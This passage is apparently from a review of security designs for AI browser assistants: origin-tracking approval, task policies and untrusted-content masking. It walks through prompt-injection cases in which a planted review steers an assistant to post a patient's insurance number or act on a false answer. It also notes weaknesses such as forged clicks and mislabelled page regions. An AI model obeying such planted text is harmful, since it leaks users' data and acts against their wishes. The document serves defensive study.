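CeLLMate also doesn't track where data came from. If its policy lets the assistant post a review on the clinic's site, a planted instruction could make the assistant include the patient's insurance number in that review. If the number had come from the insurer's site, SOPGuard would ask for approval first, so the two designs could complement each other.

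Meng and colleagues also assume that other protections stop the assistant from opening local files or changing browser settings, and stop malicious extensions from interfering with requests. The attacks on Chrome's Gemini panel broke the assumption about extensions. Websites would also have to publish their lists of requests, although the policies could come from others, such as an employer's administrators or vetted outside maintainers.

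### Hiding untrusted text from the assistant

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hides planted text from the assistant. It replaces anything the site's owner can't vouch for, such as a review or an advertisement, with a labelled placeholder. The assistant still receives the clinic's form, menus and opening hours.

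Some tasks depend on the hidden text. For example, the patient might ask whether reviewers complain about waiting times. The assistant then sends a question to a second, isolated model, which reads one review at a time. This model must answer in a form the assistant chose in advance, such as true or false, a number, a date or one item from a fixed list, and software rejects any other answer. An instruction in a review, such as "log in again at this address", therefore can't reach the assistant.

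The researchers assume that an attacker completely controls any model that reads the attacker's text, so their protection doesn't depend on training. The isolated model may return a false answer, but a value such as "true" can't carry a new instruction.

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built sites, the assistants completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, including those that depended on hidden text. Masking raised the typical cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original, though about 15% of tasks cost less, probably because the assistant had less clutter to read. In a separate test, none of the strengthened versions of the WASP attacks succeeded.

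The assistants had more difficulty with a working copy of GitLab. They solved most of the 41 kinds of task, but couldn't answer questions such as what new feature someone had requested, because the answer was free text. When the researchers let the isolated model return text that the user had first approved, the assistants recovered all the lost performance, but safety then depended again on someone recognising hostile text.

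Masking also depends on correctly labelling which parts of each page are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules for each. For sites that provide no labels, they had a model infer them from the page's structure, with all text removed so that planted text couldn't influence it. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Text in those groups would reach the assistant as if the site's owner had written it.

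### What a guarantee covers

Masking guarantees that planted text can't give the assistant new instructions, whatever wording the attacker uses, as long as the site's owner is honest, every untrusted part of the page is labeled correctly, and only restricted answers get through. This guarantee follows from the design. The 0% score on WASP is a check that the software works as intended, and couldn't establish the guarantee by itself.

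Several kinds of harm fall outside it. The table shows how each design would deal with some problems at the clinic:

| Problem | SOPGuard | ceLLMate | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review tells the assistant to post a number from the insurer's site | Asks the patient | Blocks it if the policy excludes posting | Hides the review |
| A review tells the assistant to post a phone number from the patient's clinic profile | Does nothing, because the data stays on one origin | Blocks it if the policy excludes posting | Hides the review |
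| The patient asks what reviewers think, and one review is false | Does nothing | Does nothing | Restricts the form of the answer, not its truth |
| The assistant books Tuesday instead of Thursday, with no attacker | Does nothing | Helps only if the policy specifies the day | Does nothing |
| The clinic's own site is dishonest | Asks before typing data from other sites | Depends on who wrote the site's rules | Does nothing |

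A restricted answer can still do damage. If the assistant asks the isolated model for a phone number, a hostile review can supply a false one that still meets the restriction. Nikolić and colleagues found a related weakness in GitLab. When the assistant had to choose between several projects or issues, an attacker could make the isolated model identify the wrong one, and the assistant would then act on it.

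Reading each review separately limits some of this damage. If the assistant averages 50 ratings from one to five, a single hostile review can move the average by at most 4/50, or 0.08. To move it further, an attacker has to control more reviews. But averaging doesn't help when the task depends on a single answer.

### Should narrow tools replace general assistants?

Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that developers should stop pursuing general browsing assistants and instead build specialised tools with limits written in code. He founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and draws on a year of running one. He considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, email and work systems.

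The ceLLMate results partly support this argument. A general assistant needs a new policy for each task, and models sometimes choose the wrong one. A tool that only fills in clinic registration forms needs one policy, which its developer can write and test thoroughly. That policy could block access to the patient's email, which the tool would never need, so cleverly worded instructions couldn't get the tool to read it.

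Vardanyan reports that his agent completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a test of web skills, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. WebGames measures ability across varied tasks, so the result is little evidence for keeping agents narrow. The test also doesn't measure resistance to attack.

The 1% argument also assumes that the agent has full access to the user's accounts. With a page-only default, the same 1% would expose one page. Temporary grants can restrict a general assistant almost as tightly as a specialised tool during a single task. But the specialised tool does not need anyone to set those grants correctly each time, so it suits an employer that processes the same form every day. It suits the patient less well, because they may need a different tool for each clinic, insurer and pharmacy.

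### Should organisations block AI browsers?

Gartner, a research and advisory company, recommended in December 2025 that organisations block AI browsers for now. Blocking can be justified even if attacks rarely succeed, because an organisation with thousands of employees gives an attacker thousands of assistants to try, and one success may expose other people's records. The employee who used the assistant to save time wouldn't bear most of that harm.

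Better model scores address only part of this argument. The attacks on Chrome's panel and on local files in coding tools exploited the software around the model, so improved training would not have stopped them. Approval steps can fail in the same way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research in which Claude for Chrome accepted forged clicks as the user's own. In addition, the three newer designs are research systems, so an organisation can't assume that the browser it buys includes them.

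But a complete block also removes uses that carry little risk. If a browser gives the assistant access only to a public page, an employee who summarises that page exposes little else. The University of Washington study found large differences between products, which is another reason not to treat them all alike. A clinic could reasonably block assistants from its patient records while letting staff summarise public medical guidance. To do this, it would need a browser whose limits it can verify, and without one, a complete block is safer.

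Employees may respond to a block by using an assistant on a personal device, where the organisation controls nothing. None of the attack tests measure this, so they can't show whether a block reduces the total risk.

### Do strict limits make assistants useless?

An assistant is useful largely because it can read whatever the user reads and act on it. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that earlier designs with guarantees "severely constrain utility", because the agent can't look at the page. Trail of Bits' rule that an assistant may send nothing after reading two origins would prevent the patient from using it to copy a policy number from the insurer's site to the clinic's. The strictest written rules in the *GapLeak* tests also reduced task success.

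The newer designs reduce task performance much less. SOPGuard left task scores almost unchanged, and masking recovered the GitLab tasks once users could approve text. Users would hardly notice delays of a few per cent. Masking's higher price might matter to a company that runs millions of tasks, but it would add little to the cost of filling in one registration form. But INTACT, which plans one page element at a time, was far slower than a conventional planner.

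The assistants in the SOPGuard tests often failed even without its limits. On REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, BrowserOS completed between 16% and 53% of tasks without SOPGuard, depending on the model. A limit can't cause a task to fail if the assistant already fails it, so these results might understate how much stronger assistants would lose on longer tasks that cross several sites.

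Enforced limits also shift some work to the user. SOPGuard and masking both keep tasks possible by asking for approval, but task scores don't reflect how many questions the user had to answer. For the clinic's form, SOPGuard might ask only about the policy number from the insurer's site. Someone collecting prices from 15 shops in an online spreadsheet could have to approve each price, unless the browser let them approve the whole transfer at once.
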